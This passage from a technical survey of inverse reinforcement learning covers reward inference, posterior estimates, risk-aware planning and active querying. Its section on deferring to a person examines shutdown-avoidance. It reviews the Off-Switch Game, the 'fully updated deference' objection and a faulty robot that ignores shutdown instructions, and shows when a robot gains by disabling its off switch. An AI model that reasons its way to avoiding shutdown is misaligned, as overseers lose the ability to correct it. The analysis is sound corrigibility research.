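The first term is the expert's feature counts, and the second is the expected counts under the current weights. If the expert uses motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. Learning stops when the two sets of counts match. Listing all trajectories is impossible in a large problem, so the algorithm computes the expected counts with two sweeps through the states. A backward sweep works out how likely each action is in each state, and a forward sweep works out how often the model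 visits each state. The algorithm has to repeat this planning for every update of the weights.

Suppose both of the driver's weights start at zero. The model then expects the fast road on half the trips, but the driver took it on three quarters, so the gradient is 0.25 for the fast road and −0.25 for the scenic one. The weights move apart until the model expects the fast road on 75% of trips, which happens when they differ by log 3, or about 1.10. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate from the first section. A longer record with the same proportions would give the same estimate, because the gradient depends only on the average counts. The number of trips does affect how sharply the likelihood peaks, which statisticians use to derive standard errors, but the algorithm doesn't report that sharpness.

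The gradient for the ferry's weight is always zero, so the weight keeps its initial value, as does the correction for an unvisited road segment in Google Maps. On a day with all three options, the model predicts that the driver will take the ferry 30% of the time if the weight started at 0, and over 98% of the time if it started at 5. Both versions fit the record equally well.

The formula needs a change when outcomes are uncertain. Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each trajectory's weight by the probability of its chance events, but the resulting model treats good luck as something a person can choose. Suppose a safe road has a reward of 0 and a risky one has a reward of 2 or −2 with equal probability, so both average 0. The risky road gets a total weight of ½(e² + e⁻²), about 3.8, against 1 for the safe road, so the model gives a 79% probability that the person takes it. On that road,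 the model gives the good outcome a probability of 98%, although the true probability is 50%.

Ziebart's later method, maximum causal entropy IRL, fixes this by letting each choice depend only on what has already happened. It gives 50% for each road. Its choice probabilities have the Boltzmann form, but its Q-values assume that the person will go on choosing randomly. It replaces the maximum over future actions with a smooth version:

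$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the original model a better justification. They showed that, among distributions matching the expert's feature counts, it has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the environment's own dynamics. They also found, and the original authors confirmed, that the published algorithms only approximate the expected counts when outcomes are uncertain. An exact version recovered rewards better in their experiments.

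### A distribution over routes

Maximum entropy IRL produces a probability distribution over trajectories, which the abstract by Ziebart and colleagues calls "decision sequences". Because it produces a distribution, and its name suggests that it commits to as little as possible, it is commonly mistaken for a method that infers a distribution over rewards. Gammelli and colleagues write that it "aims to find a distribution over reward functions", but the derivation that follows defines entropy over trajectories and then picks a single weight vector by maximum likelihood. Osa and colleagues correctly describe the method as optimising a distribution over behaviours, but a table in their survey lists Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method under "maximum entropy".

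The maximum entropy distribution $p(\tau\mid w)$ gives the probability of a route if the reward is $w$, while the posterior $P(w\mid D)$ gives the probability that the reward is $w$ after the data $D$. For the driver, the maximum entropy distribution is 75% fast and 25% scenic whether we have seen four trips or four million, because it describes how variable the driver is. The posterior describes how much we know about the reward, so its credible interval for the gap narrows with every batch of trips and would shrink to almost nothing after four million.

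Even Snoswell and colleagues' more careful phrase, "most non-committal reward function", can mislead. High entropy makes the predicted behaviour non-committal, but the reward function is still a definite set of numbers, including one for the ferry.

Economists have long used a model with the same formula, and their interpretation of it shows how the mix-up can arise. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that in the economic version people always choose the best option. Their choices look random because the analyst does not see parts of the reward, such as those that depend on the weather or their mood. This is a kind of uncertainty about rewards, but the hidden part is drawn afresh for every choice, while the stable part, which the analyst wants to learn, is a fixed unknown. An estimate of the stable part still needs its own measure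 of uncertainty.

### Adversarial methods and IQ-Learn

Linear rewards are too simple for many robot tasks. Guided cost learning (2016) uses a neural network instead, with the same maximum entropy likelihood. The sum over all trajectories, $Z(w)$, is hard to compute, so the method estimates it from trajectories sampled with the robot's current policy. It alternates between improving the reward using those samples and improving the policy under the new reward. According to Osa and colleagues, a PR2 robot learned to move dishes and pour water this way. The method returns one reward network and one policy.

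This alternation resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes and another is trained to detect them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), by Ho and Ermon, uses this resemblance directly. A discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner rather than the expert. The learner then trains to minimise $\log D(s,a)$, with a bonus for entropy, so it drifts towards behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

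GAIL's discriminator acts as a reward during training, but it becomes uninformative as the learner comes to match the expert. Once the learner takes the fast road on 75% of trips, as the expert does, the discriminator can do no better than guess, and $D$ is ½ for both roads. Both roads then have a cost of log ½, so neither is preferred. Osa and colleagues note for this reason that GAIL, which never chooses among the possible reward functions, can't fully count as IRL.

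Adversarial IRL (AIRL) changes the discriminator so that a reward survives. It sets

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $D$ is now the probability that the pair came from the expert. When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is ½ everywhere, so $f$ must equal the log of the expert's choice probability. For the driver, this is −0.29 for the fast road and −1.39 for the scenic one, and the gap is 1.10 once more. In longer problems, $f$ shows only how much better an action is than the alternatives in the same state, which mixes immediate rewards with later ones. AIRL therefore splits $f$ into a reward term and a term that depends on the states before and after the action. Under conditions that include certain outcomes and a reward that depends only on the state, the reward term equals the expert's reward up to a constant.

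IQ-Learn (2021) removes the contest between two networks. It learns a single Q-function, which determines both a policy, through the Boltzmann formula, and a reward, by turning the equation for $Q$ around:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

The objective applies a function that discounts large values to this reward, averages the result over the expert's data, and subtracts the value of the starting state. Without the discounting function, the terms in $V$ cancel along each trajectory, leaving the log-likelihood of the expert's actions. Different rewards can have the same likelihood. For example, adding 5 to every Q-value in one state doesn't change the choice of action there, but it raises the implied reward for acting in that state by 5 and lowers the reward of any action that leads to it. The discounting function selects among such rewards by favouring moderate ones.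 The output is one Q-function, which gives one policy and one reward.

### Many algorithms as one posterior's peak

The rules so far look unrelated to Bayesian inference. Choi and Kim, who also developed the gradient method for MAP estimates mentioned earlier, found a connection. Most of these algorithms maximise the sum of two terms. One measures how well a reward fits the behaviour, and the other expresses a preference among rewards. The logarithm of a posterior has the same shape, with a log-likelihood and a log-prior. Choi and Kim therefore write the likelihood of the data $X$ in a general form,

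$$P(X\mid R)\propto e^{\beta f(X;R)}$$

and prove that for suitable choices of the compatibility function $f$ and the prior, five earlier algorithms compute MAP estimates. The table lists their choices. The last column applies each $f$ to the driver's four trips, with β = 1 in the choice formula where one is needed.

| Algorithm | Compatibility function $f$ | Prior | Best-fitting gap, fast minus scenic |
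|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from sampled trajectories | Expert's value minus the optimal value under $R$ | Uniform | 0 |
| Maximum margin planning, without the loss function | The same, with a linear or squared penalty | Gaussian | 0 |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic form of apprenticeship learning | The worst shortfall in any feature when the best policy for $R$ replaces the expert | Uniform | Any positive gap |
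| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference between the expert's choice frequencies and those $R$ implies | Uniform | 1.10 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | Log-probability of the trajectories under the maximum entropy model | Uniform | 1.10 |

The theorem makes hidden assumptions explicit and lets researchers combine parts of different algorithms. Choi and Kim paired the compatibility function from one algorithm with the prior from another, and some of their best results came from such mixtures. The theorem also shows that choosing an algorithm partly means choosing a model. Depending on the algorithm, the same four trips imply that the roads are equally good, that the fast road is better by 1.10, or only that it is better.

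The zeros in the first two rows arise because a reward function that is zero everywhere makes the expert's value and the optimal value both zero. This gives it the highest score any reward function can get, apart from luck in the sample, and a Gaussian prior centred on zero favours it further. The full maximum margin planning method avoids this answer through its loss function, which sets a margin that grows with an alternative's difference from the demonstration. The theorem covers the method only when that loss function is removed.

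The proportionality sign is also a problem because a likelihood must sum to 1 over all possible datasets, and for most choices of $f$ the constant that achieves this depends on $R$, as it did in *Inverse Reward Design*. In the first row, the optimal value under $R$ is the same for every dataset, so it would cancel in a properly normalised likelihood. If outcomes are deterministic, this leaves the maximum entropy formula. Setting β = 4 to undo the averaging over four trips would then move the best gap from 0 to 1.10. The equivalence thus holds for $f$ as a score to maximise, which need not be the logarithm of a probability.

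The theorem also doesn't give these algorithms a measure of uncertainty, because distributions of different widths can have the same peak. With a uniform prior, multiplying β by any positive number leaves the peak where it was. For the driver, the maximum entropy likelihood and a flat prior on the gap give a peak at 1.10 and a 90% credible interval from about −0.5 to 4.1. Multiplying β by ten leaves the peak at 1.10 but shrinks the interval to about 0.5 to 1.8, the same as if we had seen forty trips. Only the maximum entropy row has a natural scale, because its $f$ is already a log-probability. For the others, the theorem is consistent with posteriors of any width.

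The priors have the same problem. Ng and Russell's penalty on non-zero rewards corresponds to a Laplace prior, which peaks at zero, and maximum margin planning's preference for small weights corresponds to a Gaussian one. The designers chose these penalties to get a unique answer, though someone might sincerely believe that a driver cares about few things, and users adjust the penalties' strength until the answer looks sensible. The prior's peak then supplies the ferry's reward. A full posterior would also have passed the prior's width on to the ferry unchanged, but that width reflects a tuning parameter. Choi and Kim's argument that the peak is a better single answer than the posterior mean is a separate dispute.

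### Gaussian processes that end in a single reward

Some methods start with a distribution over reward functions and still return only one. To let rewards depend on features in complicated ways, *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) puts a Gaussian process prior on the reward and uses the maximum entropy model as the likelihood. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which inputs with similar features have similar outputs. A kernel function sets how quickly the outputs' similarity fades as the features become less alike.

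To keep the computation manageable, they track the rewards $u$ at a limited set of points, which include all the states in the demonstrations. Given $u$ and the kernel settings θ, the rewards everywhere else have a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and variance:

$$\text{mean} = K_{r,u}K_{u,u}^{-1}u, \qquad \text{covariance} = K_{r,r} - K_{r,u}K_{u,u}^{-1}K_{u,r}$$

Each $K$ is a table of similarities between states. An exact treatment would average the likelihood over this Gaussian, but there is no formula for the average. Levine and colleagues set the covariance to zero, so the rewards equal their mean. They then search for the most probable $u$ and θ together and return the mean at those values.

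The method drops the variance, which is the part that would matter for the ferry. Suppose we know the reward at one point to be 1, the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the kernel is $e^{-d^2/2}$ at distance $d$ in feature space. At distance 1, the mean is 0.61 and the variance is 0.63. At distance 3, the mean is 0.01 and the variance is almost 1, so we know almost nothing about the reward there, but the method returns only the mean.

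Computing that variance after training would have required no planning, but the result would have left out the uncertainty in $u$ and θ. Levine and colleagues justify the approximation by arguing that anyone who used the process to predict rewards in a new environment would take the mean and not use the variance.

It did well by that standard. In one test, the reward depended on a grid cell's distance to objects of two colours, and the expert's moves did not go as intended 30% of the time. With 16 or more short demonstrations, its learned rewards produced policies as good as those from the true reward, and they also worked in new grids with the objects in different places. Maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward did worse.

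### Imitation and scoring

Limited computing power explains why large systems return one reward function, but not why researchers also returned one for a 32-by-32 grid. Much of the field wants a robot or program that behaves like the expert, and one good policy is enough for that. Abbeel and Ng said their algorithm might never recover the expert's reward and promised only performance close to the expert's, while GAIL learns a policy without recovering a reward at all.

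Rawat and Rust draw the same contrast between disciplines. IRL researchers mainly want to train agents from demonstrations, whereas economists who fit nearly identical models want to predict behaviour under conditions that have not yet occurred. One study they cite inferred Danish households' car preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used those preferences to predict the effect of lower taxes. Past behaviour offered little guidance about that effect because the tax had hardly varied. Such a forecast relies on the reward function itself, as a plan for a day with a ferry would.

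The usual tests reinforce the emphasis on policies. Levine and colleagues score a method by "expected value difference", which is how much less true reward the best policy for the learned reward collects than the true policy does. Choi and Kim report a similar measure along with the distance between the learned and true weights, and in their results the two measures are only loosely related. On a 24-by-24 grid with 144 unknown weights and ten demonstrations of 50 steps, maximum entropy IRL's learned weights were 11.98 from the true ones, yet its policy lost only 0.60 in value. Maximum margin planning's weights were only 1.26 away, but its policy lost 16.32.

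Part of the first distance may be a harmless difference of scale. But a score based on returns also does not detect errors that matter more, such as a wrong reward for a place that neither policy visits. The score takes a single policy as its input, so a method that reported a well-calibrated interval for each of the 144 weights would not score any better.

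## When is a single reward function enough?

Scoring a method only by its policy would be reasonable if one reward function were enough to find a good policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it often is. If the goal is to maximize the person's expected reward, a planner can use the posterior mean instead of the whole posterior and do just as well.

### Planning with the posterior mean

The proof takes a few lines and relies on the same linearity that speeds up PolicyWalk. From a state $s$, the value of a fixed policy is $V^\pi(s,R) = w(s,\pi)\cdot R$, where the weights $w$ count discounted visits to each state and don't depend on the rewards. Averaging over the posterior therefore gives

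$$\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s,R)] = w(s,\pi)\cdot\mathbb{E}[R]$$

The right-hand side is the value of $\pi$ under the mean reward function, so the policy with the highest expected value is the optimal policy for the mean reward function. This policy also minimises the expected loss, because the loss from following $\pi$ is $V^*(s,R) - V^\pi(s,R)$, and the best achievable value, $V^*(s,R)$, does not depend on $\pi$.

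After three fast trips and one scenic one, the posterior mean of the gap between the roads was 0.83 and the MAP estimate was 0.69. If the fast road now charges a toll that costs this driver 0.75 in the same units, paying it gives an expected gain of 0.08 under the posterior mean, but the scenic road is better under the MAP estimate. A planner who cares only about the average reward can use 0.83 and ignore the wide interval around it. Unlike the weights, the mean does not depend on the environment, so the planner can also use it on a day when the ferry runs. The ferry's mean is 0, so the fast road is still the best choice on average if the prior is right.

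The theorem applies to the posterior mean, however, and most of the algorithms in the previous section return something else. Using the mean also saves work only during planning, because computing it usually requires samples from the posterior.

Ramachandran and Amir state the result for any norm of the losses across states, which is too strong. Their proof covers the sum or any weighted average of the losses, but not the largest loss. Suppose a person chooses between A and B at home and between C and D at work, and two reward functions are equally probable. Under one, A has a loss of 0.9 and C has a loss of 1. Under the other, B has a loss of 1 and D has a loss of 0.9. A and D are best under the mean reward function, but choosing them gives a larger loss of 0.9 under either reward function. Choosing A and C gives a larger loss of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5.

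### The five-state chain

Choi and Kim argue that the posterior mean is a poor choice and that the MAP estimate is better. Their example has five states in a row and a discount factor of 0.9. Action $a_1$ moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and action $a_2$ always returns to the leftmost state, $s_1$. The true reward is 0.1 in $s_1$, 1 in the rightmost state $s_5$ and 0 in between, so the optimal policy chooses $a_1$ everywhere. The learner is given the optimal action in every state and the three middle rewards. It has to infer the other two rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, starting from Gaussian priors centred on the true values.

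The optimal policy for the posterior mean reward chooses $a_2$ in $s_1$, which contradicts the demonstration. With a uniform prior, it also chooses $a_2$ in the next state. The MAP estimate gives the correct policy in both cases.

An agent that stays in $s_1$ forever collects 10 $R(s_1)$. If a move off either end leaves the agent where it is, an agent that starts there and always chooses $a_1$ collects 2.74 $R(s_1)$ + 1.87 $R(s_5)$. Leaving is better only when $R(s_5)$ is more than 3.88 times $R(s_1)$. The true ratio is 10, but a few choices by a fallible expert leave the posterior broad, and the posterior mean of $R(s_1)$ stays well above 0.1. If the posterior means of $R(s_1)$ and $R(s_5)$ were 0.2 and 0.7, for instance, the calculated return from staying would be 0.14 higher than from leaving.

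Choi and Kim's example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two evaluate a policy differently. The theorem averages over every reward function, weighted by posterior probability, including those under which the expert made a mistake in $s_1$. For example, if the rewards were 0.4 and 0.8, staying would earn 4 and leaving only 2.59. Choi and Kim judge the policy by whether it agrees with the demonstrations and with one true reward function. Under that function, staying cuts the value of $s_1$ from 2.14 to 1.

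The optimal policy for the posterior mean reward can differ from the demonstrated policy only because the Boltzmann model allows for mistakes. If every reward function in the posterior made the demonstrated policy optimal, they would all satisfy Ng and Russell's linear inequalities, and so would their mean. An observer who is sure that the expert made no mistakes should therefore raise β, which will bring the mean into agreement with the demonstrations.

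Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates in grid worlds, using the same likelihood and prior for both. The MAP policy lost less value than the policy from the sampler's mean in seven of eight comparisons. In one of those seven, the MAP policy lost 0.16 and the other lost 2.21. If the prior and the choice model were right, the exact mean could not do worse on average, so the sampler may not have run long enough to find the mean, or the simulated expert may not have behaved as the model assumes. The results are a practical reason to use the MAP estimate when sampling is difficult.

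### Averages need a common scale

Multiplying a reward function by ten changes no optimal policy, but it multiplies that function's influence on an average by ten. With hypothesis A at 88% and B, which swaps the two roads' rewards, at 12%, the mean favours the fast road by 0.76. If B's rewards were ten times larger, the mean would favour the scenic road by 0.31. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) makes a related point about measuring how well a reward function fits an expert by the value the expert loses under it. These scores are comparable only between reward functions on the same scale, and the scale of the true reward is unknown in IRL.

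The Boltzmann model with a fixed β sets the scale of the rewards by tying the size of a reward difference to how often the person errs. A driver who preferred the scenic road by 10 would almost never take the fast one, so three fast trips almost rule out the inflated version of B. But this method infers strength of preference from consistency. If a careful driver and a careless one want the same thing equally strongly, an observer who assumes the same β for both will infer larger rewards for the careful driver, and an average over the two will favour that driver.

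*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) had to deal with reward scale explicitly. It studies agents that learn from experts who know something the agent doesn't. In one example, one door hides gold with a reward of 10 and another hides a tiger with a reward of −100. The expert knows where the gold is, so it never listens at the doors, which would give a reward of −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that copies the expert's apparently random choices earns −40.5 on average, while an agent that listens first earns 8 if listening is reliable.

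Vuorio and colleagues can plan with the mean reward because the agent never observes rewards when it acts. The cost of listening has to come from a prior, since no expert ever listened. Dividing the rewards for gold and tiger by 100 would leave the expert's behaviour optimal, but if listening still cost 1, the agent would earn −0.91 by listening and −0.41 by guessing. Vuorio and colleagues therefore rescale the inferred rewards to a known range before adding the prior on exploration costs, which they express relative to the maximum reward.

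### Risk

Suppose option X earns 10 under one reward function, which has posterior probability 0.9, and −50 under another, while option Y earns 3 under both. The posterior mean favours X, which earns 4 on average. A MAP estimate is even more misleading because it treats X as worth 10. Someone who could not tolerate a loss of 50 would need to know the distribution to choose Y.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures this. $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the average of the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, so with α = 0.9 it is −50 for X and 3 for Y. A simpler measure, value at risk (VaR), is the outcome at the edge of that worst share. For X it is 10, because X earns at least 10 with probability 0.9, and it gives no warning of the loss beyond the edge. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, known as BROIL, choose the policy that maximises a mixture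 of the mean and CVaR:

$$\max_\pi\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

In the simplest version, $\psi(\pi,R)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ if the reward function is $R$. Setting λ = 1 gives the posterior-mean policy, and setting λ = 0 optimizes only for the worst cases. In the example, X is the better choice only if λ is above 53/54 (about 0.98).

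Maximising VaR over policies is NP-hard, but CVaR is easier to maximise. Brown and colleagues do it over a set of sampled reward functions, using a linear programme whose variables are the expected visits to each state and action. Their method handled thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

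One of their test problems is a factory machine that passes through four stages of ageing. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheaper on average, but has a small chance of being very expensive, and that chance grows as the machine ages. With λ = 1 the policy never replaces parts. With λ = 0 it always replaces them in the last stage, and replaces them with some probability in the two stages before.

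Randomising in this way can reduce the risk. Suppose two options like X are each disastrous under a different tenth of the posterior. Committing to either one gives a mean of 4 and a CVaR of −50. A fair coin toss between them has the same mean, but its expected return is −20 under either bad reward function, so its CVaR is −20. The toss can still pick the option that is disastrous under the true reward function, but BROIL averages over the policy's own randomness before it measures risk, so it counts only the uncertainty about the reward.

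Worst-case planning also requires the reward functions to share the same zero point. Suppose X earns 1 and Y earns 0 under one reward function, and the values are reversed under another. Both options have a worst case of 0. Adding 5 to every outcome under the second function doesn't change how it ranks the options, but X's worst case becomes 1 while Y's stays at 0. A planner who maximises the mean would still be indifferent if the functions were equally probable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered this problem in *Inverse Reward Design*, where the robot's worst-case plans depended on how the features were encoded.

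Measuring a policy against a baseline removes the arbitrary zero, because the constant cancels. In one version of their method, Brown and colleagues define $\psi$ as the policy's return minus the demonstrator's. They tested versions with and without this baseline in a grid where a single demonstration crossed only white cells, so the penalty for red cells was unclear. The posterior-mean policy took a shortcut through red. The baseline version avoided red entirely at low λ, while the version without a baseline crossed one red cell, since white cells might be penalized too.

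In that grid, BROIL beat both maximum entropy IRL and a worst-case method on mean and CVaR. The comparison used the same posterior samples that BROIL had optimised over, so it shows that the optimisation works but doesn't test whether the posterior was right. CVaR is sensitive to errors in the posterior's tail. If a posterior put the chance of the −50 outcome at 1% instead of 10%, X's worst tenth of outcomes would average 4 instead of −50, and X would beat Y on both criteria.

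### Choosing what to ask

A robot that can request more demonstrations, or ask a person to compare two options, has to decide which request would help most. One answer is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain. With $M$ reward functions $w_i$ sampled from the posterior, the gain from a question with possible answers $q$ is approximately

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{q} P(q\mid w_i)\,\log_2\frac{P(q\mid w_i)}{\bar P(q)}$$

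where $\bar P(q)$ is the average of $P(q\mid w_i)$ over the samples. A question scores well if the sampled reward functions predict different answers. If there is only one reward function, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and every question looks equally useless.

In the road example, our uncertainty about whether the driver is type A or type B is 0.53 bits after four trips. Watching one more ordinary trip would remove about 0.07 bits of it on average, and would not reduce our uncertainty about the ferry's value. If the driver is type A and the ferry is equally likely to be worth 2 or −1, we start with one bit of uncertainty about its value, and watching one trip on a day when the ferry runs would remove 0.28 bits.

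Learning more about the reward doesn't always help us act. Once we know that one action is worse than another, we don't need to know by how much. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes two rules for gathering information. Reward-EIG maximises information about the reward itself, which suits a scientist studying what motivates mice in a maze. PAC-EIG maximises information about the mistakes in the learner's current policy. For every state and action, it classes the possible loss from not taking that action as zero, positive but below ε(1 − γ), or larger. Losses below ε(1 − γ) at every step add up to less than ε, so the learner can aim for a policy whose loss is below ε with a stated probability.

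Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use value at risk to choose questions. Their motivating example is a robot that sees a person put a vase in the middle of a table. The person may want it in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior and compute the optimal policy for the MAP estimate.
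2. For each state, compute how much value that policy would lose under each sample, and take a high quantile of the losses, such as the 95th percentile.
3. Ask the person what to do in the state with the highest quantile, and update the posterior.
4. Stop when the highest quantile falls below a chosen threshold.

For our driver, a plan to take the fast road loses 1 if the driver is type B, which has a probability of 12%. The 95% value at risk is therefore 1, and the robot should ask. If the driver takes the fast road again on the next trip, the probability falls to 4.7%, the value at risk falls to 0, and the robot stops asking about ordinary days. Under a rule based on information gain, asking would still have some value.

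*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* notes that a high loss from some starting state may come from a bad choice much later on the path, in which case the learner should ask about the later state instead. It also describes a worse failure, which occurs when the learner asks about the state where the expert's predicted action is most random. If two actions are equally good, the prediction stays random, so the learner can keep asking about a state where there is nothing left to learn. The choice of rule for selecting questions also limits the choice of posterior. Most rules need uncertainty about Q-values or about the expert's policy, and Bajgar and colleagues note that some approximate methods provide only uncertainty about rewards.

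Questions about the same environment can't resolve the ferry problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose the environment in which it watches the expert. The learner first cycles through the available environments until its estimate is reliable, then picks those with the greatest information gain. After $n$ demonstrations, the error from using the learned reward in any of those environments shrinks roughly as $1/n$, regardless of how many there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

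Choosing questions by information gain does not always beat choosing them at random. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) simulated a robot that learns a person's preferences from comparisons. Reaching a 10% error rate took 958 comparisons with random questions, 563 with information gain, and 413 with a third rule, Boundary Lookahead, which would save about 18 hours of experiments with a real person. The advantage of information gain shrank as the number of dimensions grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more comparisons than random questions did. For reward functions represented by neural networks, drawing the samples is also difficult, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) proposes a way to do it.

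A confident but wrong posterior also leads to poor questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider people who teach a robot arm to carry coffee but attend to only some aspects of the task. The posterior from such demonstrations can be misleading about the neglected aspects, and the robot then uses its first questions to correct the error. Their method identifies the neglected aspects from the demonstrations and flattens the distribution for them before the robot asks anything, while keeping what it learned about the rest. In simulation, starting with this added uncertainty did up to 30.8% better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions.

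### Deferring to a person

Planning with the posterior mean assumes that the robot will learn nothing more about the reward before it acts. If it can consult someone first, the spread of the posterior matters. Suppose an action has a value of +1 to a person with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.2, so a robot that must decide alone should act. If the robot can first propose the action to the person, who knows its value and can veto it, the −1 outcome becomes 0 and the expected value rises to 0.6.

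Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this into a model of whether a robot would let people switch it off. The robot can act immediately, which includes disabling its off switch, or switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If $U$ is the value of the action to the human, and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the robot proceed, the robot's incentive to wait is

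$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

In our example, Δ is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. "The Off-Switch Game" proves that Δ is never negative when the human chooses rationally, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

A robot that is certain the action is worth 0.2 gains nothing by asking, because it expects a rational human to agree. Any chance of human error is enough to make it act alone. If the human follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the certain robot expects a veto 45% of the time, so it values asking at 0.11 and acting at 0.2. The uncertain robot expects the human to judge correctly 73% of the time and values asking at 0.33, so it still asks. It would stop asking if the human were right less than 60% of the time, which is how often acting without asking turns out well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example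 of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

They also simulated robots that received noisy evidence about what a customer wanted. The robots did the most good when the variance of their beliefs matched that of the correct posterior. More variance strengthened the incentive to wait but made the robots less useful, especially when they had many actions to choose from. The off-switch argument therefore depends on calibration as well as uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gets a similar result when the robot uses a machine-learning model to learn the human's utilities from messages. If the human is boundedly rational, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to leave its off switch alone, because even an uncertain robot will act alone if the human's judgement is bad enough.

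The best-known objection appears in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The objection is that the robot could instead avoid being switched off, study people until it has learned all it can, and then act on its own conclusions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, because in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about $U$.

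Suppose the robot could study the human and learn with 95% accuracy whether the action is good. Avoiding the switch and deciding later would be worth 0.6 × 0.95 − 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.55. That is less than the 0.6 from asking a perfectly informed human, but more than the 0.33 from asking one who is right 73% of the time. If the robot can foresee becoming a better judge than the human, it has a reason to avoid being switched off even before it has finished learning. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve doesn't make the robot accept being switched off either. According to Arbital, the robot would average over it, as in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, and behave as if it had one fixed reward function.

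If the robot's prior and its model of the human are correct, the human also gains from this behaviour on average. According to Arbital, a prior that reliably led to the right values would largely solve the problem, but probably no one knows how to write one. An off switch is most valuable when the robot's model is wrong, and then its estimate of 0.55 may be wrong too.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot is uncertain about θ and learns about it from the human's instructions. In 10% of robots, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. A faulty robot expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever θ is, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses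 50. These losses average 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the human can ever gain, so no strategy gives the human a positive expected result.

The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but the error is in a part of the model that it treats as certain. Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown instructions raises the human's expected result to 0.9, although the robot will avoid the place where it would receive the instruction if it can. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent maximising a single reward function can meet a standard set of shutdown requirements in every environment of a certain class. As another alternative to uncertainty, it proposes several reward functions in a strict order of priority, so that the safety functions determine how the agent treats the off switch before the task reward has any influence. Someone would still have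 to specify those functions correctly, but Carey argues that relying on one small verified component is safer than relying on an entire prior.

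## How accurate are the posteriors that scalable methods produce?

Risk-averse planning, choosing good questions and deferring to a person can all go wrong if the spread of the posterior is wrong. PolicyWalk gets the spread right in small worlds, but it would need days to estimate the posterior in a world with 144 states. Newer methods are much faster, mostly because they avoid solving a planning problem at each step.

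### One step from Q-values to rewards

PolicyWalk proposes a reward function and then has to plan to find its Q-values. Most of the newer methods work in the opposite direction. They start from a set of Q-values and rearrange the Bellman equation, which defines the Q-value, to get the rewards:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Once we have a full set of Q-values, everything on the right-hand side is known, so one pass through the states gives every reward. Going from rewards to Q-values is harder because the unknown $Q^*$ appears on both sides. The standard procedure is to guess the Q-values and update them until they stop changing. With γ = 0.9, each round shrinks the largest error by at least a tenth, so reducing it a thousandfold can take 66 rounds.

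In the earlier example of the village on the scenic road, the Q-values at home might be 1 for the fast road and 0.54 for the scenic one, and those in the village 0.5 for continuing to town and 0.6 for stopping at the lake. The scenic road's reward is then 0.54 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0, and the other three rewards equal their Q-values. If we raise the lake's Q-value to 0.8, the lake's reward becomes 0.8, the scenic road's becomes −0.18, and the other two stay the same.

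ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this step in a sampler:

1. Propose a Q-value for every state and action.
2. Compute the rewards they imply.
3. Evaluate the prior at those rewards and the Boltzmann likelihood at the Q-values.
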